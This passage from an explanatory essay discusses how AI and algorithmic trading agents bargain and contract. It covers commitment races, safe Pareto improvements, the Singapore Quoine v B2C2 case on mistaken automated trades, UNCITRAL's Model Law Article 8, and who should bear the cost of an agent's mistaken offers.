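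Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. The principals change their agents' instructions so that neither principal is worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. Suppose two firm agents end up in a lawsuit that costs each principal 20. The principals could agree to replace the lawsuit with a harmless end to the talks, while telling the agents to act as though it still cost 20. The principals don't have to know how often the agents would have clashed. Each saves 2 on average if the rate is 10 percent, and 8 if it is 40 percent.

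This requires the agents to bargain under the new instructions as they would have under the old ones. If one agent learns from a bug that a failed negotiation now carries no penalty, it may hold out more often, and the other agent's principal may lose deals as a result.

### The race to commit first

If the first side to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. A seller who studies the buyer may discover that he has already bound himself to pay no more than 230, in which case her best reply is to accept. She might therefore prefer to bind herself to 270 before learning anything about him. If he reasons the same way, their commitments clash. Schelling's crossed letters show how this can happen without a mistake, but haste also leaves less time for testing, and bugs in an irrevocable program can't be fixed later.

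One response is to make commitments conditional, so that a program insists on 270 only if the other side has not already committed. This avoids some clashes, but two conditional programs may each wait for the other to give way, and the buyer may still profit by committing first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a way to remove the reward for a greedy demand. If a buyer and seller are splitting a gain of 100 and the buyer thinks 50 each is fair, the buyer accepts a demand for 70 with a probability slightly below 5/7, or about 71 percent. The seller then expects less than the 50 a fair demand would have brought, but most deals go through. If each side honestly thinks it deserves 55, a demand for 55 would succeed almost 82 percent of the time. The rule is also more lenient toward mistakes than outright refusal, though a seller who asked for 70 by mistake would still lose the deal about 29 percent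 of the time.

Another reply is to renegotiate. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied readable programs that look for an outcome that is better for both sides when their original demands clash. They found that, under mild assumptions about beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Renegotiating limits the damage from a clash, but players may still disagree about which improvement to choose and commit early to the one they like best.

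### Trades at 250 times the market price

When none of these devices catches a mistake, a court may have to decide whether the deal stands. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made on 19 April 2017.

Quoine ran an exchange and placed about 98 percent of the market-making orders on it. Six days before the trades, its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. As old orders ran out, few new ones replaced them. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers as no longer able to cover their borrowing and bought ether for them at the best price available.

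B2C2, another trading firm, offered the best price. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The usual rate was about 0.04. The customers paid roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The customers clearly had not wanted to pay such a price, but Singapore law lets a court cancel a contract over one side's mistake only if the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known of it and behaved unconscionably. No one at either firm had seen the trades happen, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether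 he wrote the program to take advantage of that.

The majority found that he did not. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, had lowered it twice, and knew nothing of Quoine's password problem. The majority also held that the customers were not mistaken about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly. Under Quoine's terms, completed trades were irreversible. Quoine had stated on its website that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that this statement was not part of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, although it won on a separate claim about breach of trust.

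Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the programs' mechanical operation ruled out the ordinary common-law rule on mistake, but he would have applied the more flexible principles of equity. Any human trader who saw these prices would have recognised a fundamental error. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court should undo such trades if both sides recognise the mistake as soon as they see it, nobody has suffered from relying on the trades, and the mistake is easy to correct.

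Mance allowed the price to count as evidence of an error, much as a buyer who hears 2,500 should suspect a misplaced decimal point. The majority refused to imagine a human checking the deal at the last moment, because both sides had chosen to trade without that check. Their approach protects people who rely on completed trades, but it also lets a firm keep an obvious windfall if nobody was watching. Low and Mik, two academics, had warned that algorithmic traders might escape the law of mistake entirely. The majority answered that a programmer need not foresee the exact mistake, and that someone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it can also lose the contract.

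That test suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer may never have considered the price it offers.

### A rule for unexpected actions

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade law commission adopted in July 2024, covers both kinds of program. It is a template that countries can adopt or change. In the guide published with it, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that a system's actions normally count as those of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. An optional provision, Article 8, makes an exception. The other side may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

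- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the seller's agent mistakenly offered the machine for 2.50 instead of 250, the buyer could hardly hold the seller to it. A mistaken offer of 230 would probably bind her, because the buyer could reasonably take it for a generous price. Article 8 also covers programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could apply after a prompt injection. A principal who uses a model that often makes a certain mistake may get less protection, since she could reasonably have expected it.

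It is unclear whether Article 8 would have changed the result in *Quoine*. The price was absurd, but a court would still have to decide what B2C2 should have known when nobody was watching the trades. Parties can also agree to different rules, and B2C2 could have pointed to the clause that made trades irreversible.

An older United Nations convention covers human typing errors. If an automated system gives a person no chance to correct such an error, they can withdraw the mistaken part of the message, as long as they report the error promptly and have not benefited from it. This gives businesses a reason to add a confirmation step.

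New legislation will take time, so the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* offers a quicker route. The institute and UNCITRAL are developing standard terms that firms can put into a framework contract or the rules of an online marketplace. A marketplace could use such terms to state in advance the prices at which it will reverse trades. Quoine failed to make this protection part of its contract.

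### Who should pay for a slip

Whether the law holds sellers to mistaken offers affects how many mistakes occur. Suppose a seller's agent makes 1,000 sales a year and, in 1 percent of them, offers to sell at 205 instead of 250. If every deal binds the seller, the ten mistakes cost her 450, so she would pay up to 405 for a check that catches nine of them. If she can withdraw for free, she loses nothing and has no reason to buy the check, even though buyers may already have spent money preparing for delivery.

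Suppose each buyer has spent 10. The slips then waste 100 a year, and the check is worth at most 90 to everyone combined. A binding rule makes the seller willing to spend too much on prevention, because most of her loss is a gain for the buyers. It also encourages buyers to look for faulty agents, since each slip earns them 45. If she can withdraw by paying the buyer's 10, she has the right incentive to buy the check, and buyers no longer have a reason to look for faulty agents.

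But a fee of 10 is too low to prevent feigned slips. A seller who has agreed to 250 and then gets an offer of 280 would still gain 20 by claiming an error and paying the fee. A fee of 30 would stop her, but that is more than an honest mistake costs the buyer. The parties can keep the lower fee only if they can check whether a slip happened, for instance against a mandate that the seller signed before the talks. A signed minimum of 250 would support her claim that 205 was a mistake, but would give her no excuse to abandon a deal at 250.
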